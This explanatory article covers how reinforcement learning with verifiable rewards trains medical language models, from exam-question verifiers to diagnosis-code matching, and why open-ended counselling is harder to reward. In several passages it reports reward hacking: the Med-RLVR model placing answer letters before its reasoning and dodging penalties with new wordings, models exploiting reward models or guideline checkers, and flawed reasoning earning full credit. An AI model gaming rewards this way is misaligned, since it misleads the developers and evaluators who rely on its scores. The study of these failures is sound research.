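# Why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps structured medical reasoning more than open-ended counselling

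## What is a verifiable reward, and which medical tasks have one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model attempts the same question several times, a checking program compares each attempt with a known result, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The method became established in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Developers have since applied it to medical licensing-exam questions, diagnoses and prescriptions. But many medical questions have no known result to compare with. A patient who asks whether a knee replacement is worth it, or how to fit insulin around night shifts, needs advice that can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. At least one large developer reports that RLVR has improved answers of this kind less than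 answers that can be checked.

### How the training works

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the same question gets different answers on different runs, some better than others. A complete answer sampled during training is called a rollout.

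The verifier is the program that checks an answer and returns the reward. For a multiple-choice question, it can be a few lines of code that compare the letter at the end of the rollout with the answer key and return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained the medical model AlphaMed this way, with eight rollouts for every exam question. A rollout earned its point only if it ended with the correct letter in a box, and the reasoning before it didn't affect the reward. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward would also give credit for intermediate steps, such as asking the patient a useful question.

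Eight rewards then have to become a change in the model. Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average of the group instead. The advantage of a rollout is its distance from that average, measured in standard deviations:

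$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts for the question. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The squared distances add up to 1.5, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.5/8}$, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

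These figures come from dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its formula. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the diversity of the group's rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the reasoning before a correct answer also gets +1.73, even if it is unsound. On a question with four options, blind guessing would produce two correct letters in eight on average, and the verifier would reward those guesses in full. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a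 reference copy of the model. AlphaMed's training ran for 300 steps, each on 64 questions.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as a bias. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65; if seven are correct, the incorrect one gets about −2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. GRPO therefore needs questions on which the model sometimes succeeds and a reward that separates its better attempts from its worse ones.

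The reward in the formula can be any number from any source, including a score that a model gives a consultation. It doesn't have to be 1 or 0, or come from an answer key. RLVR differs from other reinforcement learning in where its rewards come from.

### Imitation and learned preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used older training methods to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. People first wrote example answers, and the developers trained the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers then trained a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single score, to predict human judgements of quality. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

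SFT requires somebody to supply the whole answer. In medicine that means a doctor's written reasoning, or text from a stronger model that a doctor ought to check. SFT works for any task that someone can demonstrate, including counselling, but it trains the model to imitate the examples even if another approach would work better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents RLVR as a way to avoid this limitation. For many tasks, the right reasoning is hard to demonstrate but the final answer is easy to check, so the developer can let the model try its own approaches and reinforce the ones that produce a correct answer.

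A reward model can be used more widely than an answer key because it can score any text, even a letter of condolence. But its score is only a prediction of what people would think of the text. Training pushes the model being trained towards whatever scores well, including text that scores well because of errors in the prediction, for instance because it is long. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to represent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. They had no reliable rule for scoring general conversation, so they used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because they had found that longer training on preference scores could lead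 to hacking.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the existing set-up for learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function. For school mathematics problems, the function compared the last number in the answer with the label and returned 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training set held roughly 30,000 questions, half mathematics and half instructions with checkable constraints. On the smaller of the two models in the main comparison, the score on a school mathematics test rose from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over twelve tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8. *Tulu 3* describes the improvement as targeted. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's made the results noisier.

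### Medical tasks from most to least checkable

Whether a medical task suits this training depends on what a program could compare the answer with.

An exam question is the easiest case. The examiners have fixed the key, and the verifier compares one letter with another.

A calculated dose is nearly as easy to check. If a child weighs 20 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kg, the answer is 300 mg, and the program compares the model's answer with that. It needs rules for rounding and units, since 0.3 g is the same dose. The program checks only the arithmetic, not whether the child needed the drug.

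For a diagnosis, the usual label is a code from a standard list such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the verifier compares the model's code with the one in the patient's record or one that an expert assigned. In the American version of the list, E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications and E11.22 means type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease. If the verifier requires an exact match, a model that confuses these two codes gets the same zero as one that diagnoses a broken leg. The recorded code is also a person's judgement and is sometimes wrong.

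A treatment plan rarely has a single correct version, because two good doctors may start the same patient on different drugs. A program can still check the plan against a guideline, for example by testing whether it avoids metformin in a patient with severe kidney failure or sets the follow-up date within the recommended interval. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the term "one-sided verifiability" for such checks. A failed check is evidence that the answer is wrong, while a pass means only that none of the listed faults turned up. The paper's cases include code tests and formatting constraints, but treatment plans also fit the description well, because a plan can break no rule in the guideline and still be a poor choice for the patient.

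Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of AI agents for medical imaging. They argue that medicine is unusually well suited to verifiable training because clinical work generates its own checks, which they sort by delay. Checks of internal consistency, such as whether the tumour diameter in a report agrees with the outline on the scan, take milliseconds. Checks against templates and guidelines are also easy to program. Pathology or surgery may confirm an earlier reading of a scan days or months later. Patient outcomes such as readmission or survival come last, and many things besides the decision can influence them. This describes radiology fairly well, since a later biopsy often settles the question. It is less encouraging for treatment plans, because the quick checks cover form and rule-following, while evidence of whether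 the plan was good comes last. Zhu and colleagues also concede that models can game the quick checks. A model could satisfy a guideline checker by always recommending the most cautious follow-up interval, however urgent the case.

An explanation to a patient is even harder for a program to check. The program can compare the facts with a reference text, measure the difficulty of the vocabulary and look for required points, such as when to call an ambulance. Developers have extended this with rubric rewards, in which a second model scores the explanation against a weighted checklist, often written by doctors. But the purpose of an explanation is for the patient to understand it, and the text does not show whether they do.

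Counselling over several visits is the hardest task to give a verifiable reward. For a man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who smokes, works nights and dislikes needles, good advice in March depends on what he managed in February and on what he is willing to give up. To score the advice properly, a checker would need to compare how he fared with how he would have fared on different advice, but medical records contain only what happened. His blood sugar after six months can serve as a substitute, though it arrives late and reflects much besides the advice. Another substitute is his own rating of the visits, which may be higher for a pleasant doctor than a useful one.

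How verifiable a medical task's reward is depends more on the form of the answer than on the subject. For example, a multiple-choice question can ask which of four sentences a doctor should say to a grieving relative, and it will have an answer key. A model could improve steadily on such questions without changing how it talks to grieving relatives. It is therefore useful to distinguish structured tasks, where a program can compare the answer with a fixed label, from open-ended counselling, where quality is a matter of degree and depends on the patient's situation and preferences.

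### The claim of a "verifiability bias"

QuarkMed is a medical model that serves users of the Quark app, made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, published in August 2025, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe training it with verifiers for exams, diagnoses, prescriptions and the ordering of tests, and then in a further stage with reward models for general answers. They list "Verifiability Bias" among the limitations of reinforcement learning. Performance gains "concentrate in domains with discrete, checkable endpoints", such as ICD codes and structured options. Nuanced counselling, long-term management planning, lifestyle advice and patient education "remain under-optimized", because correctness there is "gradient, contextual, or preference-dependent".

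The passage comes from a discussion section that Li and colleagues introduce as a summary of practical lessons, limitations and future directions. They describe no experiment that tests the claim. Their benchmarks are mostly exam and diagnosis questions. They also rated general answers for qualities such as honesty and relevance, but they did this to choose between two training algorithms, and the ratings do not separate counselling from other tasks. The claim is therefore an observation by people who built a large system and watched it in use. It deserves some weight, but they do not estimate how large the gap is.

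QuarkMed's results also don't show whether the model improved more on structured tasks because their answers are easier to check or because it trained on them more. The first stage of its reinforcement learning contained only structured tasks, and in the second stage reasoning questions outnumbered general ones by about three to one. A model that practises diagnosis far more than counselling would probably improve more at diagnosis even if both were equally easy to check. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to give both kinds of task similar amounts of training.

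DeepSeek's results outside medicine come closest to measuring this. Guo and colleagues tested their model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 59.0 to 74.0. On two tests of general chat, in which another model judges the answers, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added preference rewards, and the same two chat scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. Open-ended answers therefore improved once the reward was aimed at them. It is harder to tell how much better readers would find them, because DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on a model's judgements, using the prompt format of one of those two tests.

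## How does rewarding only the final answer improve medical exam performance?

Exam questions were the natural place to try this training in medicine because thousands already had answer keys. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research made an early attempt in *MED-RLVR* (February 2025).

### Med-RLVR, step by step

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They trained it on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. One question is about the best treatment for a woman 22 weeks pregnant who has burning on urination and no fever. The correct answer is nitrofurantoin, and the other options include ciprofloxacin and doxycycline. The training data included the letter of the correct answer but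 no explanation of why that drug is safer in pregnancy.

The verifier first checked that each response put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. Responses that failed this check received −1. The rest received 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking points away for wrong letters, but accuracy fell slightly. They used PPO instead of GRPO.

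The comparison model was the same base model trained with SFT on the same questions and answers. The two models did about equally well on 1,273 MedQA questions held back from training. On less familiar material, 818 health questions from the difficult multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro, the RLVR model led by about 8 percentage points.

The 8-point lead is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning alone, because some of it may come simply from reasoning before answering. The RLVR model did this, while the SFT model had learned to output a letter with no reasoning. A fairer comparison would have used an SFT model trained on worked solutions.

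Zhang and colleagues also read the responses as training went on, and divided the process into six stages:

1. The responses are brief and ignore the required format, though some already contain sensible reasoning about the case.
2. The model adopts the format and becomes wordy, often going through the options one by one.
3. The reasoning becomes shorter and better organised.
4. The reasoning section opens with the answer, for instance "The correct answer is C", and shrinks sharply. Any explanation comes afterwards.
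5. The model writes a step-by-step analysis before the marked reasoning section, which then holds little more than the answer.
6. The reasoning moves back into its section in a concise form, although some responses still use the shortcuts.

In the fourth stage, the model gives the answer letter before its explanation, which is a form of reward hacking. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the letter cannot have helped to choose it, but the reward is the same. When Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers, the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer early. They saw similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They knew of no such behaviour in mathematics or programming, and suspected that multiple-choice questions make it possible because the list of options already contains the answer.

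Zhang and colleagues found that the medical model never checked its own reasoning, whereas models trained this way on mathematics sometimes stop, recheck a step and try again. The medical model's reasoning was also much shorter than is usual in mathematics. They suggest that multiple-choice medical questions may require less reasoning.

### How few questions are enough

Three months later, Liu and colleagues obtained much larger gains with AlphaMed. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which could already follow instructions. They had it attempt every question five times and sorted the questions into six difficulty levels by the number of correct attempts. They trained a model on 200 questions from each level, 1,200 in all.

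They repeated this with three sources: MedQA, the Indian entrance-exam collection MedMCQA, and PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research abstracts. Training on each one raised scores on all six tests. The gains reached 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA, a much harder test aimed at specialists. The models roughly matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o and then with reinforcement learning using a reward model.

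The model practises on each question many times. Over the 300 training steps, it goes through a set of 1,200 questions 16 times and produces 128 rollouts for every question. Training on more questions improved the result only slightly. The final 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed trained on just under 20,000 questions and rose from 58.7 to 76.2 on MedQA, about two points more than the best gain from 1,200 questions.

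Other researchers have not matched these gains. Guo, Ge and colleagues (*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, 2026) trained the same Llama model on MedQA's training questions with GRPO, and its MedQA score rose by only 3.1 points, from 59.1 to 62.1. Both teams measured the untrained model at about 59, so a difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. The training settings probably matter a great deal, and a gain of 15.5 points looks like the top of the range rather than a typical result.

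### Why some questions contribute nothing

Under GRPO, every advantage is zero when all eight rollouts earn the same reward. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$, the chance that eight rollouts include both right and wrong answers is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance of a mixed group is over 99% at $p = 0.5$, 57% at 0.9, and only 8% at 0.99. The formula is symmetrical, so a question that the model solves one time in a hundred also produces a mixed group only 8% of the time. As the model improves, $p$ approaches 1 for more of its training questions, and those questions rarely produce mixed groups.

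Liu and colleagues found that the share of questions still producing mixed groups fell quickly for the model trained on PubMedQA, whose reward started high and levelled off after about 20 steps. The reward kept rising throughout training on the other two sources, MedQA and MedMCQA. Doubling the training set from 1,200 to 2,400 questions raised the average over the six tests from 58.96 to 59.88 for MedQA and from 57.41 to 58.76 for MedMCQA, but lowered it from 55.71 to 55.58 for PubMedQA. Adding PubMedQA questions to a mixture of the other two also lowered the average, and they left these questions out of the final model's training data.

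The likely cause is that a program created PubMedQA's training questions by turning research abstracts into yes-or-no questions and assigning the answers from signs of negation in the text. A model can learn this pattern in a few steps, after which its rollouts agree. Initial difficulty doesn't explain the result, because all three training sets contained the same number of questions from each difficulty level. Liu and colleagues suggest question length as a rough guide to how informative a dataset is, since MedQA has the longest questions. But that suggestion is based on three datasets, which also differ in who wrote them and why.

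Wrong options that are too easy to dismiss have a similar effect. Guo, Ge and colleagues trained models on MMLU-Pro questions cut down to two options, one right and one wrong, and tested them on ten-option questions. Llama scored 53.2 when they kept the wrong option the model itself chose most often, and 49.4 when they kept the least tempting one. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0 and 39.9. With the weak options, the share of questions that every rollout solved rose quickly and the responses became shorter.

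### Hard questions helped one test and hurt others

Liu and colleagues also trained separate models on easy, medium and hard questions. The model trained only on hard questions scored highest of the three on MedXpertQA but lowest on the other tests. When they instead built up one training set by adding progressively harder questions, MedXpertQA scores kept rising. Scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA peaked at moderate difficulty and then declined, while scores on the other two tests varied without a clear pattern.

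Training on the easiest level alone still improved the model. This is consistent with the point about zero advantages, because a model that answers a question correctly in five out of five attempts can still fail on later ones. If it solves a question 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of getting all five attempts right, but more than half of the groups sampled for that question in training will still contain both correct and incorrect answers.

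Liu and colleagues do not establish why hard questions lowered the other scores, but lucky guesses may be one reason. If a model guesses blindly among four options, about 90% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct letter, and the rarest successes get the largest advantages. Guo, Ge and colleagues used another model to judge how often flawed reasoning earns the reward, and people then verified its judgements. On MedQA, this happened in 26% of the responses they examined. After they replaced the weak wrong options with more tempting ones, the figure was 11%, and Llama's MedQA score after training rose from 62.1 to 66.1.

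A good model may also miss a question every time because the wrong answer is marked as correct. When Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026) prepared the training data for their model Fleming-R1, described in *Scaling is Not All You Need*, they guarded against this by having a person review the label of any question that a leading model failed five times in a row.

Developers now commonly choose training questions by how often a model answers them correctly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLThinker*, had a small model try each question 16 times and dropped those it never solved or solved seven times or more. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed2*, gave priority to questions solved three to five times in eight, and kept some easy ones so that the model would retain its existing abilities. *Sage-Med* (2026) favours questions solved two to six times in eight, and warns against assuming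 that a hard question is useful just because the model fails it. It also notes that the success rate measures how difficult a question is for a particular model, not how clinically complex the case is.

PubMedQA's questions covered the full range of difficulty, so success rates would not have revealed the problem with the dataset. *CasePlay* (2026), in which a model writes its own practice questions from published case reports, therefore adds a second score based on whether a question requires several clinical clues, whether it takes more than one step of reasoning, and whether the wrong options are plausible.

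### What an answer key can teach

The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits of information, so the answers to 1,200 such questions carry at most 2,400 bits, equivalent to about 300 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a useful amount of medical knowledge. The model must have already learned the knowledge behind a 15-point gain from the textbooks, articles and web pages in its original training.

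The key instead selects among lines of reasoning that the model can already produce. For the pregnant woman with the urinary infection, the model might in some rollouts consider only which drugs kill the bacteria, and choose ciprofloxacin. In others it might also consider which drugs are safe for the fetus, and choose nitrofurantoin. The reward makes the second kind of reasoning more likely, and checking fetal safety can also help the model answer other questions about pregnant patients. The first stage of Med-RLVR fits this account, since some of the base model's reasoning was sensible before it had mastered the format.

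Reinforcement learning can only reinforce reasoning that appears in the model's own attempts. If the model finds the right line of reasoning once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will contain it less than 1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, because a worked solution can contain steps that the model would never have produced. But the limit on reinforcement learning can shift during training, because each update changes what the model tends to write, and later rollouts may contain reasoning that was very rare at the start.

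Researchers disagree about how much RLVR improves a model's reasoning, and *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on both sides. Yue and colleagues find that RLVR mainly makes a model reach its existing solutions more reliably, while Wen and colleagues attribute that finding to how performance was measured and report real gains when the reasoning is scored as well as the final answer.

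### Combining worked examples with an answer key

Fleming-R1 learned ways of reasoning through SFT, and RLVR then selected among them. Liu, Shu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 103,000 worked solutions written by a larger model that was given the correct answers. They then applied GRPO in two stages. The first used easy and moderate questions until progress levelled off, and the second concentrated on questions that the model kept getting wrong.

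The average score across nine tests was 55.4 for the original model, 58.5 after imitation, 61.2 after the first stage of reinforcement learning and 63.4 after the second. Reinforcement learning against the answer key therefore added 4.9 points to the 3.1 gained from imitating worked examples. A 32-billion-parameter model that could already reason well improved from 72.9 to 75.4 with RLVR and no imitation stage. Its largest gains were on two of the harder tests, including MedXpertQA, where its score rose from 26.0 to 30.3.

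Hard questions appear more useful here than in the AlphaMed experiments, perhaps because the model trained on them last, alongside questions it could solve. But the second stage also used more rollouts per question, which may explain part of the gain.

Liu, Shu and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning behind Fleming-R1's correct answers for major flaws. It found them in 6.9% of correct answers on MedQA and 8.4% on MedXpertQA, compared with 9.2% and 19.8% for a version of HuatuoGPT-o1. They did not run the same check on Fleming-R1 as it was before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that the training reduced the flaws.

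### Questions about images

Huang and colleagues tried both methods on models that answer questions about scans and other medical images. Surprisingly, training on questions without images helped more than training on questions with them. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,512 text-only exam questions raised its average over six image tests from 53.5 to 54.9, while training it on 115,456 questions about images raised the average only to 53.7. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more, going from 49.1 to 53.2 with text-only questions and to 52.3 with image questions.

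Data quality may again be the explanation. GPT-3.5 had written the image questions from figures and captions in journal articles, and Huang and colleagues regard them as noisy. After training on them, the larger model scored 55.4 on new questions from the same collection, up from 49.3, but its score on a set of pathology images fell from 65.4 to 57.1. Text training also had mixed effects, raising the MedXpertQA score but lowering a score on radiology images.

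Imitating worked solutions to the text questions sharply lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average, to 43.8. Huang and colleagues suspect that long explanations from a text-only model are poorly suited to training a model that must also interpret images. Since worked solutions helped Fleming-R1, the drop is better evidence of that mismatch than of a problem with SFT in general.

RLVR still helps newer image models, though modestly. In InfiMed2, published in September 2026, RLVR raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over five image tests from 64.8 to 66.7, after extensive medical pretraining and SFT. That model scored 46.3 on the image questions of MedXpertQA, where Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had scored 24.4 a year earlier. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from Google, scored 74.9 in the same comparison as InfiMed2. The before-and-after comparisons from 2025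 therefore still matter, though the absolute scores are mostly of historical interest.

### Adding a score for the reasoning

In November 2026, Pronesti and colleagues tested whether a medical model learns more when the reward also covers its reasoning. They used a process reward model, a reward model that scores the steps of a solution instead of only its result. Their method, G3PO, ranks the rollouts in a group by correctness first and by the score for reasoning second. It then converts the ranks into advantages:

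$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the rank of rollout $i$, where 1 is best, and $G$ is the size of the group. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the one with better reasoning gets +2.00 and the other gets +1.43. The wrong ones range from +0.86 to −2.00.

Unlike GRPO, this method still gets a training signal from a group in which every rollout is correct, because the rollouts' reasoning scores differ. It also gives some wrong answers a positive advantage. In the example, the two wrong rollouts with the best reasoning scores become more likely, whereas GRPO would make all six wrong rollouts less likely. That could preserve good reasoning that ended in a slip, but it depends heavily on the process reward model scoring the reasoning correctly.

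Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 23,500 medical exam questions without any SFT. Its average over four exam tests was 60.0 before training, 62.7 after GRPO and 65.2 after G3PO. The score for reasoning nearly doubled the gain, but the answer key was essential. When the researchers used the score for reasoning alone, the model's output on the medical tests was too garbled or inconclusive to grade. It is less clear whether the ranking itself matters in medicine, because they compared it with simpler ways of adding the two rewards only in mathematics.

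The studies that report MedQA scores before and after RLVR give a sense of how much the gains vary:

| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed 8B (Liu and colleagues) | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| AlphaMed 70B (Liu and colleagues) | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original options (Guo, Ge and colleagues) | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder wrong options (Guo, Ge and colleagues) | 59.1 | 66.1 |
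| Fleming-R1 7B, counted from after SFT (Liu, Shu and colleagues) | 67.2 | 75.1 |
| Fleming-R1 32B (Liu, Shu and colleagues) | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO (Pronesti and colleagues) | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with G3PO (Pronesti and colleagues) | 59.8 | 65.8 |

Scores can be safely compared only within a row or between rows from the same study. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scores 72.6 on MedQA in AlphaMed's results but 24.2 in those of Pronesti and colleagues. This gap is far too large to reflect medical ability and more likely comes from differences in the prompts or in how the software extracts the answer.

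Pronesti and colleagues also tested their exam-trained models on 2,242 medical prompts that require written answers, and had Claude Opus 5 grade the answers against a checklist for each prompt. The GRPO model met 45.4% of the weighted criteria and the G3PO model met 48.1%. They don't report a score for the untrained model, so these results don't show whether training on exam questions improved the written answers.

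## How are diagnoses, prescriptions and codes checked automatically?

To train a model on a hospital record that says "probable pneumonia, start amoxicillin, order a chest X-ray", a developer has to decide what counts as the correct answer, what form the model should give its answer in, and how a program will compare the two answers. QuarkMed, the Alibaba model whose developers reported the "verifiability bias", is a useful example because the first stage of its reinforcement learning covered four kinds of structured task.

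### QuarkMed's four verifiers

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on just over 700 worked examples, so that it would reason about a case and put its answer in a fixed format. Reinforcement learning then used about 69,000 items:

| Task | Items | How the verifier checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16,000 | Matches ICD codes, with help from a model |
| Prescribing | 10,000 | Extracts the drugs from a structured answer, with help from a model |
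| Ordering tests | 16,000 | Looks for keywords |
| Exam questions | 27,000 | Requires an exact match with the key |

Automatic checking relies heavily on a fixed format, because a program can easily read a code from a field labelled "diagnosis" but can't reliably find the diagnosis in a page of prose. The format also limits what the program checks. Li and colleagues list drug accuracy as the measure of success for prescribing. A check of drug names alone would score the right drug as fully correct even at ten times the right dose.

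Keyword matching is the crudest of these methods. If the label is "troponin", a blood test for heart damage, a keyword search gives the same credit to "order a troponin" and "there is no need for a troponin". An answer that orders every available test would also match every keyword, so the verifier needs a penalty for unnecessary tests.

Labels taken from patients' records also reward the model for ordering what the patient's doctor ordered, whether or not it was sensible. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by using the American College of Radiology's published criteria for when each type of scan is appropriate. The data cover 1,800 combinations of condition, clinical variant and procedure, but only 30 conditions.

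For diagnosis and prescribing, Li and colleagues give priority to rules because they are stable and harder to exploit. A model handles synonyms, codes at different levels of the hierarchy, and incomplete labels, such as a record that lists a patient's pneumonia but omits the kidney injury. Adding the model improved diagnosis by 3 percentage points over rules alone, but they report this without giving the size of the test or the scoring rule. If they scored the test with the combined verifier, part of the gain may come from using the same verifier for training and testing.

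A strong model answered each case, and medical experts reviewed the label wherever the model's answer disagreed with it. More accurate labels and harder cases each improved diagnosis after training.

After this stage, QuarkMed's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 86% of test cases, compared with 75% for DeepSeek-R1, the general reasoning model. The 11-point difference can't show how much the verifiable rewards contributed, because QuarkMed is a different model with its own medical pretraining and fine-tuning, and had also been trained to give diagnoses in the required format. On Chinese medical exams, QuarkMed scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 at the junior level (82.2% against 81.4%) and the senior level (52.4% against 38.7%), but lower at the two levels between them.

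### Checking a free-text answer with a model

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) used a model to check answers in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They wanted to train on exam questions without showing the options, since options make it possible to guess.

They started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed short questions, those that three small models all answered correctly, and those that asked which option was wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then removed questions that might have more than one correct answer and rewrote the rest as free-text problems. About 40,000 remained, half for imitation training and half for reinforcement learning.

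One of these problems describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heartbeat and a weak, enlarged heart, and asks for the most likely cause. The reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a persistent fast rhythm that starts above the heart's main pumping chambers. A model might reasonably answer "persistent atrial fibrillation", which is one kind of supraventricular tachycardia and fits the irregular heartbeat. A program that searches for the reference wording would mark this answer wrong.

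Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. They checked 200 of its decisions by hand and found that it was right 96.5% of the time on answers from the imitation stage and 94.5% on answers from reinforcement learning. A text search was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time. These differences matter when a training step compares several answers. If errors were independent, a group of eight answers would contain at least one wrong grade 36% of the time with GPT-4o at 94.5% accuracy, and more than 90% of the time with the text search. But errors on the same question probably occur together. Fewer groups would then contain a wrong grade, though the errors would do more damage in those groups.

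HuatuoGPT-o1 received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an incorrect one, and 0 for a response that skipped the reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score from 69.0 to 72.6 on MedQA, and its average over seven question sets from 59.8 to 63.9. Chen and colleagues did not run the same reinforcement learning on the original multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear how much the free-text format helped. AlphaMed later did about as well using only the option letters.

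A model used this way still needs a reference answer. It only has to decide whether two phrases name the same disease, which is much easier than deciding whether advice is good.

### Matching a diagnosis code

Codes avoid most problems with synonyms, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" lead to the same part of the ICD. But the developer still has to decide how to score a code that is nearly right.

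Suppose a patient's record contains I21.4, the code for a heart attack without the ECG pattern called ST elevation (an NSTEMI). The model produces three rollouts: I21.4, I21.9 (an acute heart attack of unspecified type) and R07.9 (unspecified chest pain). An exact-match rule gives 1 for the recorded code and 0 for anything else. A more lenient rule, made up for this example, gives 0.5 for another code in the same category, I21. The table shows the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages:

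| Answer | Exact match | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I21.4 | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.22 |
| I21.9 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R07.9 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | −1.22 |

Partial credit leaves the vague heart-attack code alone and discourages only the chest-pain code, which seems more sensible than discouraging both equally.

The result changes if no rollout contains I21.4. With two rollouts of I21.9 and one of R07.9, exact match scores all three zero, so the model learns nothing from the case. Partial credit gives I21.9 an advantage of +0.71 and R07.9 an advantage of −1.41, so the model learns to give the unspecified code I21.9.

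Closeness in the code list is also a poor guide to medical similarity. A code beginning I21.0 would earn half credit here, although it covers heart attacks with ST elevation in the front wall of the heart, which usually call for an emergency procedure to reopen an artery. Unstable angina (I20.0) would earn nothing, even though doctors often have to distinguish it from an NSTEMI. It would be better to weigh mistakes by their consequences for the patient, but someone would have to write the rule for doing so.

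### When the recorded code is wrong or out of date

The label I21.4 might be wrong. Since 2017, the American code list has had a separate code, I21.A1, for type 2 heart attacks, in which another problem such as severe bleeding leaves the heart short of oxygen. Before then, coders often recorded these patients as NSTEMIs or gave them no heart-attack code, according to *Myocardial infarction classification and its implications on measures of cardiovascular outcomes*. An older record labelled I21.4 may therefore describe a patient who would now get I21.A1, and a verifier that uses the old label would penalise the more accurate answer.

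The new code for type 2 heart attacks is also sometimes wrong. *Assessment and Treatment of Patients With Type 2 Myocardial Infarction* cites a review of 633 patients who were given the code at a large academic hospital. The reviewers confirmed a type 2 heart attack in 57% and found that 42% had injury to the heart muscle but no heart attack. If a model were trained on these records and rewarded only for matching the recorded code exactly, it would get no reward for diagnosing the second group correctly.

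Some patient records contain contradictory codes. Of the 1,037 heart-attack patients in *Liver Disease, Liver Fibrosis, and the Invasive-Management Gap in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 46 had codes for heart attacks both with and without ST elevation. The researchers counted all 46 as having ST elevation. A developer who trains a model on such records needs a similar rule, and the model will learn the rule's assumptions. The problem extends beyond American records. Alexandrescu, Bottle and colleagues (2013) examined ten years of English hospital data and concluded, as their title says, that *Current ICD10 codes are insufficient to clearly distinguish acute myocardial infarction type*.

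Random coding errors mostly make training noisier. Consistent errors are worse, because a model can raise its reward by learning to repeat them.

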